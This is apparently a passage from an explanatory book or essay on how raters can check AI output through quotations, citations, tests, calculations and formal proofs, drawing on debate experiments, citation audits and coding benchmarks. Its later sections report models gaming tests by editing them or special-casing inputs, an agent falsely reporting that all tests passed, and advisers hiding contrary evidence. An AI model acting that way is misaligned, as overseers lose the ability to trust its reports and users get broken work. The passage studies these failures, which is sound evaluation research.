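Khan and colleagues tested how verified quotations affect a judge who can't see the source. They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, which only the models could read, and a question about each story with one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two copies of a model defended opposing answers for three rounds. In "consultancy", a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

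Khan and colleagues instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations, but the first version of the instructions didn't work with AI judges. When the researchers altered the labels in finished transcripts, for instance by marking the wrong side's verified quotations as unverified, the judge was right about as often as before. They then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while it reasoned. After that, its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified, and low when the right side's were.

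So before the change, the program checked every quotation, but the check made no difference to the verdict. A debater would have done just as well with invented quotations, so its quotations were cheap talk in practice, even though the system had labelled them all correctly. Explicit instructions mostly solved this, but Khan and colleagues still list a tendency to believe unverified quotations among their AI judges' biases. They didn't run the label test on people, but in a survey of their human judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

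Another experiment varied whether the models could send arguments, quotations or both. AI judges did worst with only arguments, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with only quotations. Arguments let the wrong side explain a quotation away or suggest that it means more than it does. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, since people find a debate more natural to read with them, and a bare list of quotations would explain most answers poorly.

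### What the quotation leaves out

A sender that can't fake quotations can still choose which ones to show. In the bank's patch, the model quoted the documentation as "rate: the nominal annual rate, as a decimal". Suppose the next line reads "Accounts opened before 2010 store the effective annual rate." The quotation would pass any string match, but the patch would pay too much interest on those accounts. A developer who searched the documentation would probably notice the next line, but a rater who saw only a green label would miss it.

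GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation but not the rest of the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers using the same information a human user would have. The reward therefore couldn't distinguish a fair quotation from one that stopped just before a sentence that undercut it. The researchers acknowledge this problem and give the example of an answer that cites a study but leaves out several failed attempts to replicate it.

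Displaying the sentences on either side would be a cheap improvement, but the awkward passage may be somewhere else in the document. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who saw none of the story except what the models quoted, gave the wrong verdict in 22% of consultancies. When the researchers went through the transcripts of these failures, they found that in 74% the judge had been unable to extract key evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to fit and avoided those that would have exposed it. In only 14% had the judge gone along with an adviser who offered no plausible evidence at all. (A verdict could have more than one cause.)

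The judges suspected that something was missing and asked about it, usually without success. When no contrary quotation appeared, they couldn't tell whether the adviser had none or was hiding one. Unraveling fails in this situation because the receiver doesn't know what evidence the sender has.

Khan and colleagues had an adviser write several versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the most persuasive one. Even with the quotation checker running throughout, the AI judge became less accurate as the number of versions grew, because the selection helped advisers with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Training a single adviser on approval would probably also make the judge less accurate, since it too rewards whatever persuades the judge.

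### An opponent with the same source

A second model that has read the story and argues against the first can supply what the first left out. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debates, compared with 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues gave each debater half as many words as an adviser, so the debates didn't give judges more to read. Selecting for persuasiveness also had the opposite effect in debates, where the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

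A calculation with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a model can find a genuine quotation that seems to support its answer for 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. An answer with such a quotation is then right with probability $0.95/(0.95+0.70)$, or 0.58. Now add an opponent who finds a quotation that seems to refute 60% of those wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. For an answer that survives,

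$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{quoted, not refuted}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.9}{0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.4} = 0.75$$

That probability just reaches the rater's approval threshold. The opponent's silence is now informative because an opponent with a good refutation would have used it. If the opponent can refute only 30% of the wrong answers, the probability falls to 0.64 and the rater should reject the answer.

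The result therefore depends on how good the opponent is. Judges were still wrong in 12% of debates, mainly because of weak opponents. In 67% of those debates, the debater with the right answer used its evidence poorly. Often it didn't quote a passage in the story that would have settled the matter, or it repeated a quotation from an earlier round. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all, so a better debater might not have helped.

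These debaters were mostly versions of GPT-4-Turbo, and current models would presumably search a short story more thoroughly. That should help the honest side find the decisive passage and the dishonest side find misleading ones. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the stronger models gained more when defending right answers, which is some reason for optimism about stories of this kind.

The ten-point advantage over a single adviser also depends on the design. The researchers told half of the advisers to defend a wrong answer. An ordinary assistant isn't told to mislead, so an opponent may have less to correct in everyday use. Debate also helped only when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In earlier trials where the judge was a copy of the debaters and knew as much as they did, debate was less accurate on nine of ten benchmarks than asking the model directly. Hearing stronger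 models argue didn't help a weaker judge either.

Menick and colleagues had already proposed an opponent as a remedy for selective quotation, and they suggested that one could also help test a claim such as "no US president was ever an AI researcher". The opponent would try to name a president who was, and its failure would count as support for the claim. This wouldn't work for a claim such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", because no single quotation could prove or disprove it.

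Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. Without the quotation checker, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would be unable to tell. Khan and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature, where an opponent would have to find the contrary passage among thousands of papers instead of in one short story.

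## Citations: whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

A rater can check a quotation against a document already at hand, but checking a citation means finding the document first and then seeing whether it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gives an example from an audit of AI agents that answer biomedical questions. One model reported that vaccine efficacy against COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and it cited a paper by its number in PubMed, the standard index of biomedical research. The percentage was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. The PubMed number belongs to a real paper, but that paper is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

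### Three checks of rising cost

Three checks apply to a citation, corresponding to the earlier questions about genuineness, content and bearing. The existence check is whether there is a source with the stated title, authors, date and identifier. The content check is whether the model reports the source's content accurately. The support check is whether that content, read in context, gives good reason to believe the claim. The vaccine citation passes the existence check but fails the content check.

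Lawyers already use different methods to catch three kinds of citation error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends a free lookup tool for catching cases that don't exist, and a careful read for real cases that don't say what a brief claims. Catching cases that a higher court has since overturned takes a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. An overturned case exists and may say exactly what the brief reports, but it's no longer good evidence of what the law is.

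| Check | How to do it | Rough cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look the source up in an index | Seconds | The index has gaps, or the title is real and other details are not |
| Content | Open the source and read the relevant part | Minutes, more behind a paywall | The abstract leaves out the detail that matters |
| Support | Judge the source's quality and scope, and whether later work has overturned it | Minutes to hours | Competent readers disagree |

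Only the existence check is close to mechanical, and even there software is better at confirming references than rejecting them. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a program over 2.2 million citations from AI and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match. People then searched for these by hand and found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, which left 739 invalid citations. The work took 16 people about a month. Jeong's first count inflated the number of invented references more than tenfold because the program recorded a missing paper whenever a busy server refused a request.

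Asking a language model to look up a reference is a poor substitute for looking it up directly. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references to judge, half of them invalid. Even with online search switched on, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### References written from memory

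A language model can write a reference from memory, and nothing in that process requires the work to exist. If the work doesn't exist, the reference is a fabrication that only looks like hard evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports how often models fabricate references without web search. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. A program then searched four indexes for every title, and the researchers reviewed each likely match by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if no index held a paper with that title.

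Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, in 10.2% of its responses, and Ministral 3B, a small model, did so most often, in 98.4%. Ministral 3B never named a real paper with an identifier that led to it. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. The remaining third were refusals or cited real papers with some details wrong.

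Refusals explain the lowest score. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying that it couldn't supply reliable details. It therefore answered 47.9%, and it fabricated 21.3% of those answers:

$$0.479 \times 0.213 \approx 0.102$$

A model that declined every prompt would have a fabrication rate of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses and declined fewer than 3% of prompts, so a reference it supplied was more likely to be real than one from Claude Opus 4.8. It also named a real paper in at least 84% of its responses, compared with at most 38% for Opus 4.8.

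Which model is more useful depends on how much an error matters. The earlier rater gains 1 point for a correct approval and loses 3 for a wrong one. If any real paper counts as correct and the rater approves every reference, the rater earns at least 45 points per hundred prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7 with Claude Opus 4.8. Declining helps only if the model declines the prompts it would have got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 apparently wasn't selective enough.

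Finding the paper is only part of an existence check, because other details in the reference may be wrong. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Some references combined a real title with an identifier for something unrelated, such as a heart study whose identifier led to a paper on orthodontics. Raters would call that reference false if they followed the identifier but real if they searched for the title.

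These rates probably overstate what most users see, because many assistants now search the web and people don't usually demand a complete reference for a particular gap. Fifty of the 69 passages had carried an invented reference when they were published, so for some of them there may be no obvious real paper to name. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's November 2026 article for a Russian magazine, reports on a Stanford retest of 50 known weaknesses of language models. The researchers gave the prompts from the original studies to twenty newer models, and the newest almost never invented references. Both results could be right, since a general request for literature lets a model pick a famous paper, while a gap in a specific passage may call for an obscure one.

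### Which references models invent

Xu and colleagues found that a paper's fame and age greatly affect whether a model's reference to it is valid. They asked 13 models for papers in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of the references. Half were invalid, with rates from 14.23% for the best model to 94.93% for the worst. The models had invented 27.61% of the references dated 2000 and 98.75% of those dated 2025.

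This is probably because a model's training data stops at some date, and papers published shortly before then have had little time to collect mentions. A classic paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so its details are easy to learn. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, well-known papers kept coming back, while invented references tended to change from run to run. Average rates also differed by field, at 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries.

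In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references, varying the wording of the request. The models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's rates for individual models, which range from 11.4% to 56.8%. The direction of the difference is more trustworthy, because all ten models fabricated a larger share when asked for recent work.

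This pattern makes a rater's knowledge a weak safeguard. A rater who knows the field will recognise its classic papers, which least need checking. A recent paper by unfamiliar authors needs checking much more, but it raises no suspicion because real recent papers are often unfamiliar too. Naser suggests trusting a reference if several models name it independently, and found that 95.6% of works named by at least three models existed. But that filter would presumably also favour famous papers and leave real but obscure ones in doubt.

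### Invented references in published papers

People who use these models could catch invented references before publishing, but many evidently don't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are preprint servers where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

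The audit estimates how many references are fake without identifying which ones. It searches for each title in two large databases, filters out websites and badly parsed entries, and searches for the rest on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues measured how common that was before language models came into wide use and attributed the later excess to the models. If 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 have none now, the method counts four as invented.

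The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess over the earlier rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held for the rest of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative, mainly because they counted only titles that don't exist. Their method misses real titles with invented coauthors, the error that Topaz and colleagues found so often. It also misses invented titles that several papers have already cited, since the Google Scholar step accepts repeated citation as a sign that a work exists. In addition, the four collections cover only part of the scientific literature. But the estimate could be too high in one respect. Papers from 2025 cite newer work than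 papers from 2021 do, and the databases have had less time to index it, so some of the excess could be real papers not yet listed.

Slow indexing probably doesn't explain much of the rise in untraceable references, because smaller audits in which people confirmed each case also found increases. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four computing conferences and found no untraceable titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) counted a reference as invented only if it contained demonstrably false information, such as page numbers that don't exist. At the main conference on computing education, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

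Moderation and peer review stopped few invented references. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv moderators had about 4.5 times the rate of invented references in accepted ones, although moderators don't systematically check references. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

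Invented references are hard to catch partly because most affected papers contain only a few among many real ones. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up three at random has about a 15% chance of finding at least one. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of respondents who review papers said they don't check references thoroughly.

Invented citations in published papers also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. A rater who searches for an invented title may therefore find an entry for it, and will wrongly pass the citation if they check only that the entry exists.

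### Real sources that don't support the claim

Systems that use retrieval, which means searching before they answer, have much less need to invent sources. Jeong gave three models access to ten biomedical databases and asked them questions that researchers haven't settled. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations did not lead to a real source. Another language model compared each real source's title and abstract with the claim and judged that 15.9% of the sources did not support their claims.

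That figure depends on the judge. It was 10.6% with a model from a different developer. Checking full papers instead of abstracts gave 16.1% on a small sample, so relying on abstracts doesn't seem to have been the problem. Human checkers without medical training flagged fewer citations and often disagreed with the AI judges. Medical experts have not yet reviewed the citations.

The figure also depends on how a judge treats partial support. The judge that reported 15.9% found that another 46.7% of the citations supported their claims only partly, and just 37.4% supported them fully. Some of the partial cases must be harmless, such as a sentence that combines a finding from the source with common knowledge. But others could be sentences that turn a correlation into a cause, where the source doesn't support the part that matters.

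In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
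|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 would clear the rater's approval threshold of 0.75 if it applied to citations. The relevance score is a particularly misleading guide to whether a source supports the claim. GPT-5.4 was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at finding pages on the right topic, but worse at reporting facts that were on them. A rater who skims the linked page learns roughly what the relevance score measures, which is whether the page is on topic.

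The scoring is strict, however, because a citation fails if the facts are contradicted, absent or merely uncertain. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model's linking remarks could count as unsupported claims. Other benchmarks have produced better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In law, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that AI research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

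Definitions of an unsupported citation vary so much that a single percentage would be misleadingly precise. A reasonable estimate is that when search-connected systems cite a source that exists, the source clearly fails to support the claim between one in twenty and one in five times, and that a strict judge would find fault with up to half of these citations, or possibly more.

Most of these audits also check only whether the cited page backs the stated facts, not whether the page is reliable. If a model cites a blog that repeats a false rumour, and reports the rumour accurately, the citation can get full marks.

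Counting only the citations that a model chose to give also misses the ones it could have given. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines citation accuracy as the share of an answer's citations that support their statements. In its example, four of seven do, for an accuracy of 57%. But the sources that the system had found could have supported ten accurate citations, so the answer included only 40% of those available. An answer with one accurate citation could score 100% and leave every other statement unsupported, much as a model that declines most prompts can have a low fabrication rate.

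### Whether retrieval moves the failure

Retrieval may shift the failure from citing sources that don't exist to citing sources that don't support the claim. There is good evidence that it nearly eliminates invented sources. The 2026 models invented 35.3% of references when they worked from memory, while Jeong's agents, which had retrieval, invented 0.7%. The models and tasks also differ, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap. One of Jeong's three models, GLM-5.1, was an exception. It invented about 15% of its few citations, but most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it supplied from memory instead of looking them up. This may also be why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from turning on online search, since a model can have a search tool and not rely on it.

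It is harder to tell whether retrieval makes models more likely to cite real papers that don't support their claims. Topaz and colleagues didn't test support, so models that cite from memory may misuse real papers just as often. Even if the rate of misuse stayed the same, misuse would account for most of the bad references once retrieval had removed most of the invented ones. If real sources failed to support their claims 15.9% of the time with or without retrieval, 100 references written from memory would include about 35 that were invented and another 10 that were real but unsupportive. Checking whether each source exists would catch 77% of these bad references. Among 100 references found through retrieval, fewer than one would be invented and about 16 would be unsupportive, so the same check would catch only 4% of the bad ones.

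Onweller and colleagues offer some evidence that heavy retrieval makes citations less reliable. As they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models attribute facts to the wrong pages when they have to combine a lot of material. A rater who took a long list of working links as a sign of careful research would have been most confident in the reports with the least reliable citations.

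### A court case with an opponent who checked

Court cases show what happens when someone has a reason to read the sources. Invented citations became a famous problem in 2023, when a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases made up by ChatGPT. A more recent case from Nevada illustrates the different checks. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) is openly hostile to the organisation involved but quotes the judge's order at length.

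Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a local lawyer represented a woman suing several Nevada brothels. After the judge dismissed claims in the case, they asked him to reconsider. The local lawyer had used AI on the papers, and nobody had checked the citations properly. One defendant, Bistro, replied that some of the cited sources didn't exist, some quotations weren't in the cases cited, and other cases didn't support the claims they were cited for. The woman's lawyers called these complaints quibbling. Their next filing contained more misquotations, which Bistro also reported.

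About a month later the lawyers filed an amended motion. A central argument was that under Nevada law a contract signed under threat is void, meaning it never had any force, and not merely voidable, meaning the threatened person may cancel it. The motion cited two cases for this, *Cross* and *Marcum*. *Cross* does not exist, which a lookup would have shown within a minute. *Marcum* does exist, so somebody would have had to read it to find that it doesn't address the question.

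One of the lawyers told the judge that the argument still stood without the two cases. The woman's new local lawyer then admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support it, so the bad citations had hidden the fact that the claim had no legal authority behind it. The judge struck the filings, refused to reconsider, and ordered the organisation and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees.

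A correction can also make an error harder to catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in the other side's brief. The opposing lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. A word search could no longer reveal the problem, and only someone who read the decisions could show that the accounts were false. The defendants read them and wrote to the court again.

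Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712.

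New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though some of the latest decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

A fall in invented cases doesn't necessarily mean fewer false accounts of real ones. Charlotin's database records the two separately, and its entry for one British case from November 2025 lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented ones. The database can include only errors that somebody noticed and a judge then wrote about, and a misrepresented case is much easier to miss than an invented one.

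Even these counts depend on opponents like Bistro, who had access to the same law reports, the skill to read them and a direct interest in finding every error. Most raters have no such interest. A rater with 72 seconds per reply could look up *Cross* and find nothing, but would probably have to take *Marcum* on trust.

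## Tests, calculations and formal proofs that can be run again

Competent readers have much less room to disagree about whether a test passes, a sum is right or a proof satisfies a checking program than about whether a source supports a claim. A rater can repeat the test, calculation or proof check, and the result doesn't depend on who produced the original. A rater who runs the tests doesn't need the model's statement that they all passed, which doesn't provide the same assurance.

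This makes tests, calculations and formal proofs the strongest candidates for hard evidence in a justification. But a successful run can establish a much narrower claim than the answer the rater has to judge.

### What ten passing tests are worth

Suppose a patch has a bug that affects 5% of inputs. A test on a randomly chosen input misses the bug with probability 0.95, so ten independent tests all pass with probability

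$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The buggy patch therefore passes all ten tests more often than not. Now take the earlier rater, who approves an answer if it is at least 75% likely to be correct, and who sees patches of which 60% are correct. If correct patches always pass and every wrong one has a bug of this size, then after $n$ passes

$$P(\text{correct}\mid n\text{ passes}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.95^{n}}$$

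| Tests passed | Chance that a buggy patch passes them all | Chance that the patch is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None run | – | 0.60 |
| 10 random | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 14 random | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 59 random | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Any number, with inputs chosen to pass | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Ten random tests are not quite enough for approval, but fourteen are. Software can often run thousands of tests, so their number is rarely the obstacle.

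The more serious problem is in the last row. An author who chooses the test inputs can always pass, even without knowing about the bug. A programmer who forgot about leap years when writing a function will probably forget about them again when testing it.

A test also needs an expected output. For the bank's patch, that output came from the model's own formula, so the test had the same rounding error as the patch. Even random inputs would not have exposed the error. The figure of 0.60 assumes that someone independent knows the right outputs, and finding them is often harder than picking inputs.

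### Tests from the model, the user and a hidden evaluator

When a model writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gives an example that involves no cheating. Dhuri gave coding agents small programming tasks and wrote hidden tests from the task descriptions before any agent ran. In one condition, the agents had a rules file with instructions to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The tasks didn't ask for these identifiers.

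Three of the four agents followed the task, but OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the rule and scored 67.7% on the hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it said that it had finished and every test passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had written did pass, but they tested a program built to a requirement that wasn't in the task. All 11 steps came from four small projects, and the instructions were contradictory, so this is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens.

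A user's tests don't repeat the model's misunderstanding, but a model that can see the tests can fit its work to them. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete AI agents from written requirements. The coding agents could try their work on two visible cases per task, and the researchers then tested the finished builds on six hidden ones. Builds that ended development with at least 90 points out of 100 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

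Some of that drop comes from the design, since the hidden cases cover requirements that the visible ones leave out. But the builders had those requirements in writing. A user who checked only the two visible cases would have accepted products that did almost none of the other things they were supposed to do.

Tests that an evaluator keeps hidden from the model are the best evidence of the three, because the model can't tailor its work to particular cases. They still cover only what their author thought to include.

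### Patches that pass hidden tests and are still wrong

The best-studied hidden tests are in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and a program runs the project developers' tests on it, including the ones they wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that people screened for quality.

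Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 highest-ranked systems. They had a language model write further tests for code that the correct patch affected but the original tests never ran. They then had it write plausible wrong patches, and added tests to reject any that passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the collected patches. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

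In one problem, from the web framework Django, the patch had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed that test but would fail if someone had stored the password as a number, because they never converted it to text.

Some of the rejected patches may be defensible. The request to Django's developers, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, contains nothing about numerical passwords, and language models helped determine which alternative patches counted as equivalent to the official one. If the 19.78% figure is right, a patch that passes the original tests is correct about 80% of the time. That is above the rater's threshold, but approving every such patch would score only about 21 points per hundred patches.

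An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), also found wrong patches among those that passed all the developers' tests. It traced 36.4% of the certainly wrong patches to faulty extra changes. A rater with little time could therefore start by checking the parts of a patch that go beyond the task.

The evaluation organisation METR applied a stricter standard, which was whether a project would accept the patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes how four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have turned down roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. (They accepted only 68% of the human patches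 that their projects had in fact adopted.)

Some of the rejected patches had bugs or broke other code, but others were just badly written, which these tests don't measure. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so current tools probably do better.

A failed test can be misleading too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, which models had often failed, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Experienced engineers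 chose overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review chose them in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers seem to have trouble telling when tests check too little.

### Models that make the tests pass

The tests in those studies were weak, but nobody had tampered with them. A model that can see or edit the tests has other ways to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take these shortcuts by setting tasks that no honest solution could pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. A correct program fails such a test, so any model that passes has taken a shortcut.

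GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected result. It passed 2.9% of short programming puzzles with the same kind of change. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, or interfered with the comparison between actual and expected results. Claude models mostly edited the tests, and OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

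On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took a shortcut 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests. On the larger SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving it the option to flag a faulty task and quit lowered the rate to 9%, though the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

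Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful shortcuts, but the models then solved fewer ordinary problems. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, but the models could still write special cases to pass them.

Tests in ordinary work rarely contradict the instructions so directly, and these models date from 2025, so the rates don't measure how often a current model cheats on a normal task. They do show that when a model controls the tests, a wrong program can pass almost as easily as a right one. A pass is then close to cheap talk, even though the tests really ran. Developers who reward passing tests during training also reinforce any shortcut that the tests don't catch.

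A rater can recover much of the evidence by running an untouched copy of the tests and adding a few inputs the model hasn't seen. The untouched copy catches edited tests, and the new inputs catch code that works only for the original inputs.

### Calculations

Suppose a model advises a household to buy a heat pump. The heat pump costs €6,000 more than a new boiler and saves €600 a year, so it pays for itself in ten years. Anyone can confirm that 6,000 divided by 600 is ten.

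The calculator can't confirm that €600 is the right saving or that division is the right formula. If plausible savings range from €400 to €800, the same formula gives anything from 7.5 to 15 years. It also ignores what the household could have earned on the money. At 4% interest, the payback time $n$ satisfies

$$600 \times \frac{1-1.04^{-n}}{0.04} = 6{,}000$$

which gives about 13 years. With the lower saving it rises to 23 years, and with the higher one it falls to nine. The arithmetic is right in every case, so a sender that wants the household to buy can report 7.5 years and pass the check.

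The recomputed sum is hard evidence that, if these inputs and this formula are right, the result is ten years. Other evidence, such as an energy bill or an installer's written price, may settle an input. The right formula depends on what the household cares about.

One advantage of a calculation over a quotation is that the rater can change the inputs. Trying €400 instead of the model's €600 takes seconds and shows whether the advice depends on that figure. This is usually more informative than repeating the original calculation, since a model with a calculator rarely gets the division wrong.

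Longer calculations need a program, and running the same program again will repeat its errors. A bug in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, is an extreme example. Lean can work out a result step by step from its logical definitions or, much faster, by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole original text.

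The security company could use the mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Rerunning the compiled code would have produced the same wrong result every time, so the error shows up only when someone computes the answer another way.

### How a small program checks a large proof

Lean checks proofs step by step using a component called the kernel. Suppose Lean's library contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even, and a model has proved that 12 is a multiple of 4. Combining the two proves that 12 is even. The kernel checks that the library's result applies to numbers like 12, that the model's proof establishes exactly the condition this result requires, and that the conclusion matches the statement the model set out to prove. A long proof contains a great many such steps, and the kernel rejects the whole proof if any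 of them fails.

The kernel only has to check a proof, not find it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the software that helps people construct proofs can be faulty without harm, because the kernel rejects invalid results. It would also reject an invalid proof from an AI model. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, few enough for people to audit, while the surrounding tools and library have millions.

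A formal proof about a program can also cover every possible input, so it can rule out even a bug that affects 5% of them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system, using a similar proof checker called Rocq. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. It also uncovered a bug in the formal model of the processor, which matters because the proof applies to the real machine only as far as that model is accurate. The paper warns that the theorem covers a precise statement, not the vague claim that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

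### A counterexample in five pages

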